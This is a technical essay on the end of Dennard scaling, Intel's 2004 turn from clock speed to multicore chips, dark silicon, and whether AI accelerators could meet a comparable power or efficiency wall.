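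Intel's engineers settled on a hafnium-based compound, but their first transistors were hard to turn on and slow. The new insulator bonded poorly with the silicon gate above it, and its vibrations scattered electrons in the channel. Replacing the silicon gate with metal solved both problems. The 45-nanometre chips that Intel put into production in 2007 had less than a tenth of the previous gate leakage.

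High-*k* insulators did not stop the leakage between source and drain, which had been rising about threefold per generation, according to Bohr and colleagues. But they improved control of the channel, so designers could get 25% more current than in the 65-nanometre generation at the same source-to-drain leakage, or less than a fifth of the leakage at the same current. The 60-millivolt limit remained because it depends on the electrons' thermal energy, not on the insulator.

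### What new transistor shapes can gain

Later designs put the gate around more of the channel. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin of silicon with the gate on three sides. Intel introduced FinFETs in 2011, in its 22-nanometre generation. Futurum Group's *How Intel 18A-P Transistor Breakthroughs Shape CPU Design for Diamond Rapids* (2026) reports that they performed 37% better at low voltage than the flat transistors of the 32-nanometre generation. In gate-all-around transistors, the gate surrounds the channel completely. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, adopted FinFETs in its 16-nanometre generation and has now moved to gate-all-around transistors for its 2-nanometre process, the journalist Lammers reports.

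Surrounding the channel with the gate weakens the drain's influence and brings the swing closer to 60 millivolts, which allows a lower threshold for the same leakage. But the total gain is small. A transistor that must reduce its current by a factor of 100,000 needs a threshold of 400 millivolts if its swing is 80 millivolts, and 300 millivolts if its swing is a perfect 60. Chipmakers can gain those 100 millivolts only once, and one ordinary generation of Dennard scaling would have lowered the same 400-millivolt threshold by 120 millivolts.

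This limit also applies to transistors made from more exotic materials. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025), a review of carbon nanotube transistors, finds that an ideal gate wrapped around a nanotube would approach 59.6 millivolts. A real nanotube transistor, with a 5-nanometre gate that did not fully wrap the tube, reached about 73 millivolts.

The gain still matters in current chips. Intel (2026) measured about 30% higher clock speeds at roughly 0.5 volts in its 18A process than in its FinFET designs. Some of this comes from a separate change, delivering power from the back of the chip, which reduces the voltage lost on the way to the transistors. The follow-on process, 18A-P, lowers the lowest available threshold by a further 10 millivolts. With a swing of 70 millivolts, that step would increase those transistors' leakage by about 40%. In 1999, Borkar expected a first step of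 nearly 70 millivolts.

Engineers would need a different kind of switch to get below 60 millivolts at room temperature. In a tunnelling transistor, electrons pass through the barrier instead of over it, so their thermal energy no longer sets the limit. Cooling the chip, which Dennard's group discussed in 1974, would also lower the value. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the ideal value is about 15 millivolts. Dennard, Cai and Kumar returned to the idea in 2006, but ordinary data-centre chips still run hot.

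### The voltage record

Chipmakers lowered voltage in step with transistor size for only about a decade before leakage stopped them. Horowitz and colleagues note that voltage in the fastest processors began to lag as early as the 180-nanometre generation. Dennard, Cai and Kumar found that, over many generations, supply voltage fell roughly as the square root of channel length. Halving the channel length therefore lowered the voltage by about 29%, whereas Dennard scaling would have halved it. The three researchers believed chipmakers lowered voltage more slowly to keep performance rising without the rapid growth in leakage that lowering threshold voltages faster would have caused.

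Horowitz and colleagues attribute the thirtyfold rise in power density mainly to designers' pursuit of more performance. Because clocks sped up more than gates did, power density rose by an extra factor of 1.4 per generation, or nearly 4 over the four generations from 0.5 micrometres to 130 nanometres. Faster clocks therefore account for a substantial part of the rise, but not all of it.

By the time the threshold voltage stopped falling, designers had used up much of the room for extra heat. If they had raised clock speeds only as fast as the gates improved, chips would have reached the same leakage limit at a lower power density.

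Supply voltages have continued to fall a little since 2005. A chip's supply voltage varies with its clock speed, so manufacturers usually quote results at several voltages. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details next-gen 18A fab tech* reports Intel's 2025 results for part of an Arm processor core tested at 1.1 and 0.75 volts. At 0.75 volts, 18A was 18% faster than Intel's previous process, or used 38% less power. VLSI Symposium (2026) reports that 18A-P gained about 9% in performance at the same power, also at 0.75 volts. SemiWiki reports that TSMC's 2-nanometre process has its largest efficiency gains over FinFETs at 0.5 to 0.6 volts, with 20% more speed and 75% less standby power at 0.5 volts.

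| Process generation | Supply voltage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 0.5 micrometres, early 1980s to mid-1990s | 5 V | Horowitz and colleagues |
| 250 nanometres | about 2.5 V, from the 10 V per micrometre trend | Horowitz and colleagues |
| 130 nanometres | about 1.3 V, from the same trend | Horowitz and colleagues |
| 90 nanometres, fast chips | 1 to 1.2 V | Dennard, Cai and Kumar |
| Intel 18A, 2025 | 0.75 and 1.1 V in tests | Tom's Hardware |
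| TSMC 2-nanometre | 0.5 to 0.6 V at the low end | SemiWiki |

In about twenty years, the industry has lowered supply voltage from 1.1 volts to 0.75, a fall of about 32%. Dennard scaling would have lowered it by roughly as much in one generation. Chips that need high clock speeds still run above 0.75 volts. If the trend of 10 volts per micrometre had continued, the 22-nanometre chips of 2011 would have run on 0.22 volts. This calculation doesn't work for the newest processes because, as Shape of Code points out, names such as "2-nanometre" no longer correspond to the size of anything on the chip.

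Smaller transistors still save energy because they have lower capacitance. But Hiramoto and Wakabayashi report in *Advanced Logic Transistor Innovation Towards "Beyond 2nm" Technology* that improvements in speed and energy use have slowed and that rising power density has become a critical concern.

Most of the power an AI accelerator uses under heavy load goes to switching. *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* reports this for the H100, with leakage making up most of the rest. This is consistent with designers having kept thresholds high enough to control leakage, but high thresholds also leave the supply voltage little room to fall when a chip reaches its power limit. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on NVIDIA's B200, a GPU from the generation before Rubin with a power limit of about 1,000 watts. When the chip slows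 down to stay within that limit, its voltage drops by a much smaller percentage than its clock speed.

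## The clock-speed stall of 2004 and the turn to multicore chips

Once chipmakers could no longer lower the supply voltage with each generation, raising the clock speed required far more power. Intel was especially vulnerable because it had designed its main processors for high clock speeds and marketed them on that basis. In May 2004 the company cancelled its next two single-core designs and committed nearly its whole range to chips with two or more cores.

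### The push for clock speed

A processor carries out each instruction in a series of stages, called a pipeline, that works like an assembly line. Each stage has one clock cycle to finish, so splitting the same work into more stages leaves less logic in each and lets the clock run faster. In a 2001 conference talk, *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's architecture chief, estimated that clock speeds had risen 50-fold in a decade, with a factor of about 13 from better manufacturing technology and about 4 from changes in design.

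The Pentium 4, which Intel launched in late 2000, took this approach furthest. Its pipeline had 20 stages at first and 31 in Prescott, the version released in early 2004. A longer pipeline uses more energy for the same work. The storage circuits between the stages switch with the clock, so more stages mean more switching. The processor also predicts which way a program will branch and starts on the next instructions before the branch is resolved. When a prediction is wrong, a longer pipeline throws away more half-finished work.

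*The Future of Microprocessors*, a 2011 review that draws mostly on Intel's data, compares successive designs as if Intel had made them all with the same technology. Deep pipelines gave the smallest performance gain for their area and power, and reduced energy efficiency the most. Gelsinger admitted in 2001 that Intel had given up efficiency for speed, saying "We make big fat transistors to drive up the frequency," according to The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips*.

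### May 2004

Intel planned to replace Prescott in 2005 with a chip code-named Tejas and to sell a server version called Jayhawk. On 7 May 2004, Semiconductor Digest (2004) reported that Intel had dropped both. According to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*, Intel shifted resources from Tejas to dual-core designs and moved their planned release forward by 12 to 18 months.

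Intel's spokespeople described the cancellation of Tejas and Jayhawk as a change of priorities. Bill Kircos told IT World Canada that the decision had nothing to do with engineering or manufacturing difficulties in preparing the chips for volume production. He told eWeek that faster progress on dual-core processors had made the two chips unnecessary. But IT World Canada also mentioned reports that both chips drew even more power than Prescott, and R&D World linked the cancellation to trouble with high-frequency processors at 90 nanometres.

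Later that month Paul Otellini, Intel's president, attributed the change to heat. Without the turn to multicore, Intel "would have run into a power wall", he said in CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*. He added, "You just can't ship desktop processors at 150 W." CRN put Tejas's power at around 100 watts, so Otellini was probably talking about where the designs were heading. The New York Times' *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004) reported that Intel had acknowledged a "thermal wall", and quoted IBM's chief technologist, Bernard Meyerson, as saying "Classical scaling is dead."

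Kircos and Otellini could both have been right. Intel may well have been able to manufacture Tejas, and Gordon Haff, an analyst quoted in *Intel Changes Course on Desktop, Server Chips*, thought it could most likely have overcome the engineering problems. But Intel would still have had to sell a very hot chip for ordinary desktop computers, when two cooler cores could do more work for the same power.

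The 150-watt limit was therefore more commercial than physical, and Intel has since sold desktop processors that can draw over 250 watts. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) names power as the main reason clock speeds stalled, and calls further increases in power "questionable from an economic perspective".

Intel's fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in November 2004, after the company cancelled a 4-gigahertz version. In February 2005, Intel announced that it had completed its first production runs of dual-core processors (Intel, 2005). They went on sale that spring at clock speeds of up to 3.2 gigahertz. By then Intel had introduced model numbers to stop customers from judging performance by gigahertz.

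### Why two slower cores beat one fast one

Lowering a core's voltage and clock by 15% cuts its switching power by about 39%. Two such cores together use 1.23 times the power of the original core and can do 1.7 times the work. To keep total power the same as the original core's, both cores can run at 79% of the original voltage and clock, because 2 × 0.794³ is about 1. The pair then does 1.59 times the work. A single core would need a 59% higher voltage and clock to match that, which would quadruple its switching power.

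The table applies the same calculation to a hypothetical core that uses 100 watts for switching. The calculation leaves out leakage and assumes the work splits perfectly between the cores.

| Design | Clock and voltage | Switching power (W) | Work per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One core | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| One core, faster | 1.2 | 173 | 1.2 |
| One core, much faster | 1.59 | 400 | 1.59 |
| Two cores | 1 | 200 | 2 |
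| Two cores, slower | 0.85 | 123 | 1.7 |
| Two cores, slower still | 0.79 | 100 | 1.59 |

Voltage usually can't fall by as large a percentage as clock speed. *Thousand Core Chips* (Borkar, 2007) assumes that a core at half the clock speed needs 70% of the voltage, so it uses 0.5 × 0.7², or about 25%, of the power. Together, two of these cores match the original core's output using about half its power.

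Intel's power ratings roughly followed the cube rule. Intel rated the 3.8-gigahertz Pentium 4 at 115 watts. Its first dual-core processor had two cores of much the same design running at 3.2 gigahertz, 16% slower. The rule predicts 2 × 0.842³ × 115, or 137 watts, and Intel rated the chip at 130. A program that could use only one core ran slower on the new chip, even though the chip was rated at slightly more power.

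### Pollack's rule

Designers could also have used the extra transistors to build one bigger core. They had done this for years, adding circuits that find several instructions to run at once or reorder them to avoid waiting. Fred Pollack, who directed Intel's microprocessor research, noticed that performance grew more slowly than area. EE Times' *Multicore gives more bang for the buck* (2007) reports that, with comparable manufacturing technology, each new Intel design since the 386 takes two to three times the area of the previous one and delivers 1.4 to 1.7 times the performance.

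Those figures are close to the square roots of 2 and 3, which are 1.41 and 1.73. Under Pollack's rule, a core's performance grows roughly as the square root of its area. The rule is an observation about past designs and doesn't follow from physics.

Doubling the logic in a core gives about 40% more performance. Borkar estimated that using the same transistors for a second core could give 70 to 80% more. Shrinking a core to a quarter of its area should likewise leave it with about half its performance. Four such cores fit in the space of the large one and together do twice the work.

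Pollack's rule is less reliable for power than for area. Many researchers assumed that a core's power grows in proportion to its transistor count. Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, objected that power also depends on voltage and clock speed, which no longer followed their old trends. They fitted separate curves for area and power to data from real 45-nanometre processors. Area rose roughly with the square of performance, as Pollack's rule predicts, but the power curve needed a cubic term.

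### Amdahl's law

Extra cores help only with work that a program can divide. If a fraction *s* of a program's running time is serial, meaning that it has to happen in sequence on one core, then *N* equal cores speed up the program by:

speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

Under Amdahl's law, the serial part of a program limits how much extra cores can speed it up. In Borkar's example, a program that is 6.7% serial runs only 8 times as fast on 16 cores as on one, and no number of cores could make it run more than 15 times as fast. If 20% of the program is serial, six cores make it 3 times as fast, and the maximum speedup is 5 times.

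Pollack's rule favors many small cores, while Amdahl's law favors fewer large ones. Borkar compares a chip with 12 large cores to one with 144 small cores that uses the same power. Each small core is a twelfth the size of a large core and has about 0.3 times its performance. If there is enough separate work to keep every core busy, the small cores together deliver about 43 times the output of one large core (144 × 0.3), while the 12 large cores deliver 12 times.

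A single program's speedup depends on how much of it is serial. If the serial share is 6.7%, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 6.9 on the large cores and 4.1 on the small ones. The small cores do worse because most of the running time goes to the serial part, which runs on one slow core. If the serial share is 1%, the speedup is 10.8 on the large cores and 17.8 on the small ones. Borkar suggested combining a few large cores with many small ones and adding special-purpose cores such as graphics engines.

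These limits mattered less for servers, which can give each core a different customer's request. Desktop programs often had one main stream of instructions, so programmers had to rewrite them to benefit from the new chips. AI arithmetic is far easier to divide, so Amdahl's law constrains performance much less within an accelerator.

### What stalled and what continued

From the Intel 386 of 1986 to the Pentium 4 of 2003, clock speed and transistor count each rose 200-fold, and performance rose about 1,000-fold, according to *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022). After that, clock speed and transistor count no longer rose together. *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts* (Wang, Furman and colleagues, 2024) collects thousands of results from SPEC, a standard set of processor tests. SPEC has had several versions, and the table gives averages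 for the machines that manufacturers submitted under each.

| Version of SPEC | Average clock (MHz) | Average cores per machine | Average cache (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 319 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| 2000 | 2,220 | 2.4 | 11.8 |
| 2006 | 2,519 | 8.3 | 19.4 |
| 2017 | 2,571 | 16.5 | 30.8 |

The average clock speed rose sevenfold between the first two versions, by 13% between the next two, and by 2% between the last two. Each version stayed in use for several years, so the table doesn't show exactly when the stall began. The averages also include many servers, whose designers accept slower clocks in return for more cores. The fastest desktop chips now briefly exceed 6 gigahertz, less than twice the Pentium 4's top speed.

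Single-thread performance, the speed at which one core runs a single stream of instructions, slowed but did not stop growing, because larger caches and better designs still made each core faster at the same clock speed. *Trends in Processor Architecture* (González, 2018) gives a growth rate of 52% a year from 1986 to 2003 and about 22% afterwards, which lengthens the doubling time from 20 months to three and a half years. By the late 2010s, growth had fallen to a few percent a year.

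Transistor counts kept growing, from 42 million in the first Pentium 4 to 336 billion in NVIDIA's Rubin. This 8,000-fold increase is a doubling every two years for 26 years, although Rubin also uses about eight times as much silicon. Parallel throughput, the total work that all the cores can do on a divisible task, grew with the transistors.

GPUs had slower clocks than CPUs in 2004 and still had room to raise them. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019) finds that GPU clocks were still rising with each generation in 2019, and that power density stayed roughly level until it jumped at 7 nanometres, for which there were only eight products. The paper takes this as a sign that Dennard scaling mostly still held. But designers who must meet a power limit will choose a voltage, clock speed and number of active circuits that keep power density level, whether or not the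 transistors follow Dennard's rule.

### Gelsinger's forecast

Gelsinger had described the problem three years before Intel cancelled Tejas. His 2001 talk extended existing trends to 2008, with transistor counts and clock speeds doubling every two years, dies growing by 14%, and supply voltage falling only slightly. The resulting power was "prohibitively large for any practical application". He said he didn't think anyone knew how to cool a 5,000-watt chip. According to The Register, he warned that if the trends continued, chips would match the heat of a nuclear reactor by about 2010 and that of the sun's surface by 2015. These comparisons make sense for power density but not for temperature.

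His remedies were close to what the industry later did:

- Put several CPUs on one die. Two would rarely reach maximum power at the same moment, and the chip could slow itself down if they did.
- Let one core switch between two streams of instructions, so that it has something to do while it waits for memory. This adds about 10% more logic and less than 10% more power, for over 30% more throughput.
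- Enlarge the caches, because memory circuits use about a tenth of the power of logic.
- Build special-purpose hardware for tasks with a lot of parallel work.

Yet Gelsinger ended the talk by predicting that the microprocessor of 2010 would have a billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 gigahertz and perform over a trillion operations per second. The table compares this prediction with two products of 2010, Intel's six-core desktop processor and NVIDIA's GTX 580 graphics chip. The table's figure for the CPU's operations per second is the one *The Future of Microprocessors* gives as typical for processors of the time.

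| Quantity | Forecast for 2010 | CPU | Graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 1 billion | 1.2 billion | 3 billion |
| Clock speed | 20 to 30 GHz | 3.3 GHz | 1.5 GHz |
| Operations per second | over 1 trillion | about 0.1 trillion | 1.6 trillion |

His transistor forecast was right, but his clock-speed forecast was six to nine times too high. His forecast for operations per second was about ten times too high for CPUs and too low for graphics chips. At 25 gigahertz, a chip needs only 40 operations per cycle to reach a trillion per second. The GTX 580 graphics card had 512 small cores that could each do a multiplication and an addition every cycle, so it could complete 1,024 operations per cycle at a much lower clock speed. Intel had passed a trillion operations per second in 2007 with an experimental chip made of 80 identical tiles.

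Gelsinger's clock forecast was already more cautious than the trend, since doubling every two years from the Pentium 4's 1.5 gigahertz would have given 48 gigahertz by 2010. Intel also had a reason to distrust cautious forecasts. In 1989 it had predicted that the processors of 2000 would run at over 250 megahertz, which seemed bold at the time but was only about a sixth of the speed they reached.

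### Signs before the stall

Dennard's group described the leakage problem in 1974, and Borkar calculated its growth in 1999. Pollack had also published his figures on diminishing returns by 1999. When the Pentium 4 appeared, supply voltage was already falling more slowly than transistor size. IBM had already chosen a second core over a bigger one in its POWER4.

Memory also lagged behind processors. While processor clocks sped up 50-fold, the clock of the external connection to memory sped up less than 10-fold, and the time to fetch data from main memory barely changed. By 2001, a processor could have run hundreds of instructions during a single fetch, up from a few in earlier years. Each further increase in clock speed therefore improved performance less, in addition to using more power.

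Even so, Intel expected to sell processors of 10 to 20 gigahertz by the end of the decade, according to *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors* (LaPedus, 2003), published 15 months before the company cancelled Tejas. Intel's engineers had built an arithmetic unit that ran at 5 gigahertz, and at 6 in the laboratory. They also had "sleep transistors", which disconnect idle circuits and were expected to cut their leakage by a factor of 10 to 100. But Borkar estimated that these would reduce a chip's total power by only 10 to 20%. Under the cube rule, a 20% saving would allow a clock about 8% faster at the same power, whereas Intel wanted one at least three times as fast. The arithmetic unit showed that a small circuit could run at 5 gigahertz, but it left open whether a whole chip of such circuits could be cooled.

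Not every warning from those years came true. The semiconductor industry's 1999 roadmap warned that a "red brick wall" of problems with no known manufacturable solution could stop transistors from shrinking by 2005, and the 2001 edition brought the date forward to 2003. Much of the worry was about current tunnelling through the gate insulator. Intel solved that problem with a new material in 2007, and transistors kept shrinking.

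Engineers had also foreseen the leakage that stopped the threshold voltage from falling, and no new insulator could fix it. The warning about voltage was therefore the more informative one in 2001. The standard equation was enough to calculate how voltage would affect power, as Gelsinger's projection did. He and Intel misjudged how much of the gap better circuits could close.

### The dark silicon forecast

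Adding cores didn't restore constant power density, because each generation doubled the number of cores that would fit on a chip while voltage could fall little further. Hardavellas (2012), in *The Rise and Fall of Dark Silicon*, notes that transistor counts had risen tenfold in a decade while supply voltage had dropped only 30%. In 2007 Borkar estimated that a 3-square-centimetre die filled with large cores would eventually draw almost 1,000 watts.

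Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues worked out what this meant for the five generations from 45 to 8 nanometres. They combined three models:

- **Transistors.** The industry's roadmap implied clocks 31% faster and power per core 35% lower with each generation. A more conservative projection, also by Borkar, gave 6% and 23%.
- **Cores.** Data from real processors gave the least area and the least power that a core of a given speed would need.
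- **Whole chips.** The model estimated how fast 12 parallel test programs would run on chips with CPU-like or GPU-like cores, in four arrangements of large and small cores. It included cache misses, memory bandwidth and the serial part of each program.

"Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling" fixed the budget for the cores at 125 watts and 1.11 square centimetres, which matched four cores of a 3.2-gigahertz Intel processor. For each generation, its model added cores until it ran out of power or area, or until doubling the number of cores improved performance by less than 10%. It counted any leftover silicon as dark.

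In one example, a core from an Intel Core 2 Duo used 15.63 watts and occupied 22.3 square millimetres at 45 nanometres. On the roadmap's assumptions, it would use 1.88 watts and occupy 0.71 square millimetres at 8 nanometres. The chip's area could hold 156 of these cores, but 125 watts could power only about 67, so 57% of the silicon would stay dark. With the conservative power figures, the same 125 watts could power 36 cores, leaving 77% dark.

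Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues predicted that, across the full set of programs and with the best choice of cores, 21% of the chip would be dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8. Doubling performance every generation would have made chips 32 times as fast by 8 nanometres. Their model gave an average speedup of 7.9 times under the roadmap's assumptions, which had chips reaching 8 nanometres in 2024, and 3.7 times under the conservative assumptions, which had them reaching it in 2018. They warned that multicore chips might stop being the main source of better performance as early as 2014, and that chipmakers could then lose the economic reason to keep shrinking transistors.

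As Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues suspected, the roadmap's assumptions were too generous, implying that the Core 2 Duo design would run at 11.8 gigahertz at 8 nanometres. But power was only part of the reason for the dark silicon. When the researchers raised the power budget to 500 watts, eight of the 12 programs still ran no more than 10 times as fast, because they did not contain enough parallel work. A chip running those programs would leave silicon dark even with unlimited cooling. For ray tracing, a graphics task that divides very well into parallel work, the model produced a design with 4,864 cores that left only 8% of the silicon dark. AI arithmetic is much more like ray tracing in this respect than like the typical test program.

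### Slower clocks and specialised circuits

Designers could also slow cores down instead of switching some off. Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011), in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*, proposed running more cores, or all of them, at a lower clock speed in each generation. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues had left out designs that slow the clock without lowering the voltage, because lowering both saves more power. Bin Sohail and colleagues replied that this reason no longer applies once the voltage has reached its minimum.

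The argument for using more, slower cores rests on the time that cores spend waiting for memory. Suppose a program needs data from main memory 5 times per 1,000 instructions, each fetch takes 400 clock cycles, and each instruction otherwise takes half a cycle. Memory then accounts for 2,000 of every 2,500 cycles, or 80% of the time. Halving the clock speed doubles only the other 20%, so the program takes 1.2 times as long. Since each slower core uses half the switching power, twice as many can run on the same total power, and together they do about 1.67 times as much work.

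In their simulations, this approach beat dark silicon by 81% at 11 nanometres on memory-intensive work but performed about the same on arithmetic-heavy work. The benefit also depends on memory bandwidth growing with the number of active cores. The SPEC averages fit this result, since the number of cores doubled between the last two versions while clock speed hardly changed.

Designers also filled silicon with circuits that use little power, such as cache. *The Future of Microprocessors* describes a 1-square-centimetre die at 45 nanometres that, if filled with logic, would hold 75 million transistors and use almost 90 watts. A die of the same size with 50 million logic transistors and 6 megabytes of cache fits a 65-watt limit, which is roughly how Intel built the Core 2 Duo.

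Specialised circuits made better use of the space. A circuit built for a single task, such as decoding video, can be 50 to 500 times as energy-efficient as a general-purpose core, according to the same review, and it can stay off until needed. Hardavellas proposed chips with many such cores, most of them switched off at any moment, and *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020) describes this as common practice in devices with tight power limits. Few programmers had written for special hardware while single cores were getting 50% faster every year, because an ordinary processor would soon catch up, but the stall removed that reason.

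The same shift led to AI accelerators. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) call specialised chips the main remedy for the slowdown in transistor scaling. But they expect the gains to diminish, because a designer can tailor a circuit to a task only so far with a given number of transistors.

Chipmakers kept shrinking transistors after 2014, and their chips exceeded 125 watts. But the 125-watt budget in the 2011 forecast works out at about 113 watts per square centimetre of core area, slightly more than the figure of about 105 for Rubin's compute dies.

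## What would count as a similar wall for AI hardware

People who expect AI hardware to hit a wall often have the clock-speed stall of 2004 in mind. From 1986 to 2003, clock speeds doubled about every 2.2 years. In the 22 years since the fastest Pentium 4, the top speed of desktop chips has not quite doubled, so the doubling time is now at least ten times longer. Many slowdowns are much milder. In Koomey's figures, for example, the doubling time for energy efficiency rose from 1.57 years to 2.6. Comparing AI hardware with the 2004 stall therefore requires specifying the kind of limit and the quantity it would stop.

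### Three meanings of "wall"

Some walls are physical limits, which money cannot remove. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found that erasing one bit must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, lists this among several limits that data-centre hardware is still very far from reaching. For computing speed, it puts the gap between current hardware and the physical limit at roughly 35 orders of magnitude.

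Other physical limits are closer but apply only to one kind of device. The 60-millivolt minimum swing holds for ordinary transistors at room temperature, and a colder chip or a tunnelling transistor can get below it. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* lists thermal noise, tunnelling and random variation in the light that prints the circuits as obstacles to shrinking transistors further. It cites the industry's 2022 roadmap, which projected that shrinking would level off around 2028. The 1999 roadmap had warned of an end by 2005, so such dates deserve some caution. Even if the 2028 date is right, it limits only how many transistors fit in a given area, and chipmakers could still use more area.

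A wall can also be a cost that rises until buyers stop paying. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) describes a "power wall" that held processors to around 4 gigahertz, yet desktop chips now exceed 6, and some draw over 250 watts. Accelerators have passed a similar limit. In the undated editorial *It's Getting Hot In Here*, Gwennap recalls that 300 watts once seemed the most a high-end chip could use, before new products went past 900. Rubin draws 1,800 watts.

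The point at which cost becomes a wall depends on what the buyer gets for the money. In Synopsys' *Rethinking Compute in the Age of AI*, AMD's Vamsi Boppana jokes that "The real limit is my CFO." According to the article, customers will find a way to justify an expensive system if it performs ten times better. But *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the trends in AI hardware's power use and cost "prohibitive".

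Finally, some apparent walls are only delays while engineers get a new technique ready for production. Tunnelling through the gate insulator looked like a wall in 2005, but Intel had a replacement material in production by 2007.

A limit is a cost if some buyers already exceed it by paying more. It is probably a delay if a laboratory device exceeds it and the remaining problems are in manufacturing. A physical limit should stop every device of the same kind at about the same value, whatever its price, and theory should predict that value.

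The 2004 stall came from both a physical limit, leakage, and Intel's belief that it couldn't sell much hotter desktop computers. A company that buys accelerators by the thousand can spend far more on cooling each chip. Leakage could therefore stop AI chips at a much higher power than it stopped the Pentium 4, or it could limit a quantity other than power.

### Which quantity would stop growing?

After 2004, clock speed stalled while transistor counts and parallel throughput kept rising. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* similarly argues that Moore's law has either stalled already or will soon reach physical limits, depending on the measure. At least four quantities are relevant for AI hardware.

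| Quantity | What determines it | What could raise it if power per chip stopped rising |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one accelerator, in operations per second | its power × its operations per joule | less energy per operation |
| Operations per joule | the energy of the arithmetic, of moving data, and of leakage | better circuits, shorter data paths, simpler arithmetic |
| Operations per second in one rack | the rack's power × its operations per joule | more chips in the rack, or more efficient ones |
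| Total usable compute | number of chips × speed of each × share of that speed put to use | more chips, or better use of them |

Each of these needs a stated number format, because a chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones has not become twice as fast at the same task. Switching to 8 bits is still valuable if the AI model works equally well with them.

A limit on one quantity may leave another free to grow. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*, reports that operators are turning to clusters spread over several sites. Power and cooling limit the compute at one site, but total compute can still grow if the network between the sites is good enough. Shilov also lists network congestion and communication overhead as problems.

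Epoch AI's estimate of a possible "latency wall" is more specific than most claims about walls, and specific enough to test. To train a model, a cluster repeatedly passes data forward through the model's layers and then works backward to adjust them. These steps happen in sequence, so each takes some minimum time however many chips the cluster has. Processing more data in each pass helps, but beyond a certain batch size the extra data improves the model less and less. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that, with current GPU setups, this wall would cap a training run of a given duration at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² operations. A different network layout, faster communication or larger batches would raise the cap.

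### The argument by analogy

The case for a repeat of 2004 has three premises:

1. Energy per operation falls more slowly than operations per chip rise, so power per chip climbs.
2. Heat removal, power delivery or the supply of data caps what a chip or rack can sustain.
3. No other route, such as more silicon, more chips or simpler arithmetic, keeps the chosen quantity growing.

If all three are true, growth in that quantity slows as clock speed did.

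The first premise follows from the two rates, because a chip's power equals its operations per second times its energy per operation. Suppose an accelerator starts at 1,000 watts and doubles its speed every generation, while its operations per joule improve by a factor of 1.4. Its power then has to rise by a factor of 2/1.4, or 43%, each generation. The last column of the table shows its speed if nobody can supply or cool more than 2,000 watts.

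| Generation | Intended speed | Operations per joule | Power needed (W) | Speed with a 2,000 W cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 1,429 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.96 | 2,041 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.74 | 2,915 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.84 | 4,165 | 7.7 |

Once the cap takes effect in the second generation, the chip's speed still grows by a factor of 1.4 per generation, the same rate as its energy efficiency. A power cap alone therefore only slows the growth. For an accelerator's speed to nearly stop growing, as clock speed did, operations per joule would also have to stop improving. Clock speed stalled even though energy per switch kept falling, because chipmakers used the energy savings to add cores. An accelerator's speed measures the combined work of all its arithmetic units, so the same savings would increase it.

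### What would support or refute each premise

A similar wall would require accelerator power to keep climbing. Power climbs if speed grows faster than operations per joule across a series of accelerators, measured on the same work in the same number format. That premise would be false if package power stayed level for several generations while speed kept improving at its old rate. Measured power is better evidence than thermal design power. The amount of silicon also matters, because package power can climb with little change in power density, as it did from the H100 to Rubin.

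**Something caps the chip or rack.** This premise holds if any one of heat, power delivery or data supply reaches its limit, so refuting it requires showing that all three can still be extended. Good evidence for a cap would be power ratings that stay flat even though customers would pay for more, or arithmetic units that spend a growing share of their time waiting for data. A chip that slows down at its rated power is weaker evidence, because the manufacturer chose that rating and may raise it in the next chip.

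A product that cools and powers a chip with much higher power density, and costs little compared with the chip, would be strong evidence against a cap at today's level. If this works only in a laboratory, the limit may still delay the industry for years.

**There is no way around the cap.** This premise is the hardest to establish because it rules out every alternative. A single route that kept the chosen quantity growing at its old rate for several generations would refute it. That route would have to be repeatable, and shrinking number formats can be repeated only a few times. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers halves their size twice, and two more halvings leave a single bit. Evidence for the premise would include narrower formats that make models noticeably worse, packages that can't get any larger, and bigger clusters that add little useful work per extra chip.

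The premise is also more plausible for some quantities than for others. It is easiest to defend for the speed of a single chip, because adding more accelerators can't make one accelerator faster. For total compute, its defenders have to explain why buyers couldn't install more chips.

### Who expects a wall, and who doubts it

Lin, Pao and colleagues make the most explicit comparison with 2004 in *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (June 2026). They compare the energy needed to run large language models with the old power wall, and expect the strategy of making everything bigger to end as the gigahertz race did. They also warn that "An analogy, however, is not a theory", and describe their paper as a conceptual survey with no new experiments, so it presents the argument more than evidence for it.

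*Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (July 2025) blames the same threshold-voltage problem that caused the 2004 stall, and proposes chips that compute with the physical behaviour of their own components. The limit it describes applies to the current way of building chips, and a different approach might avoid it.

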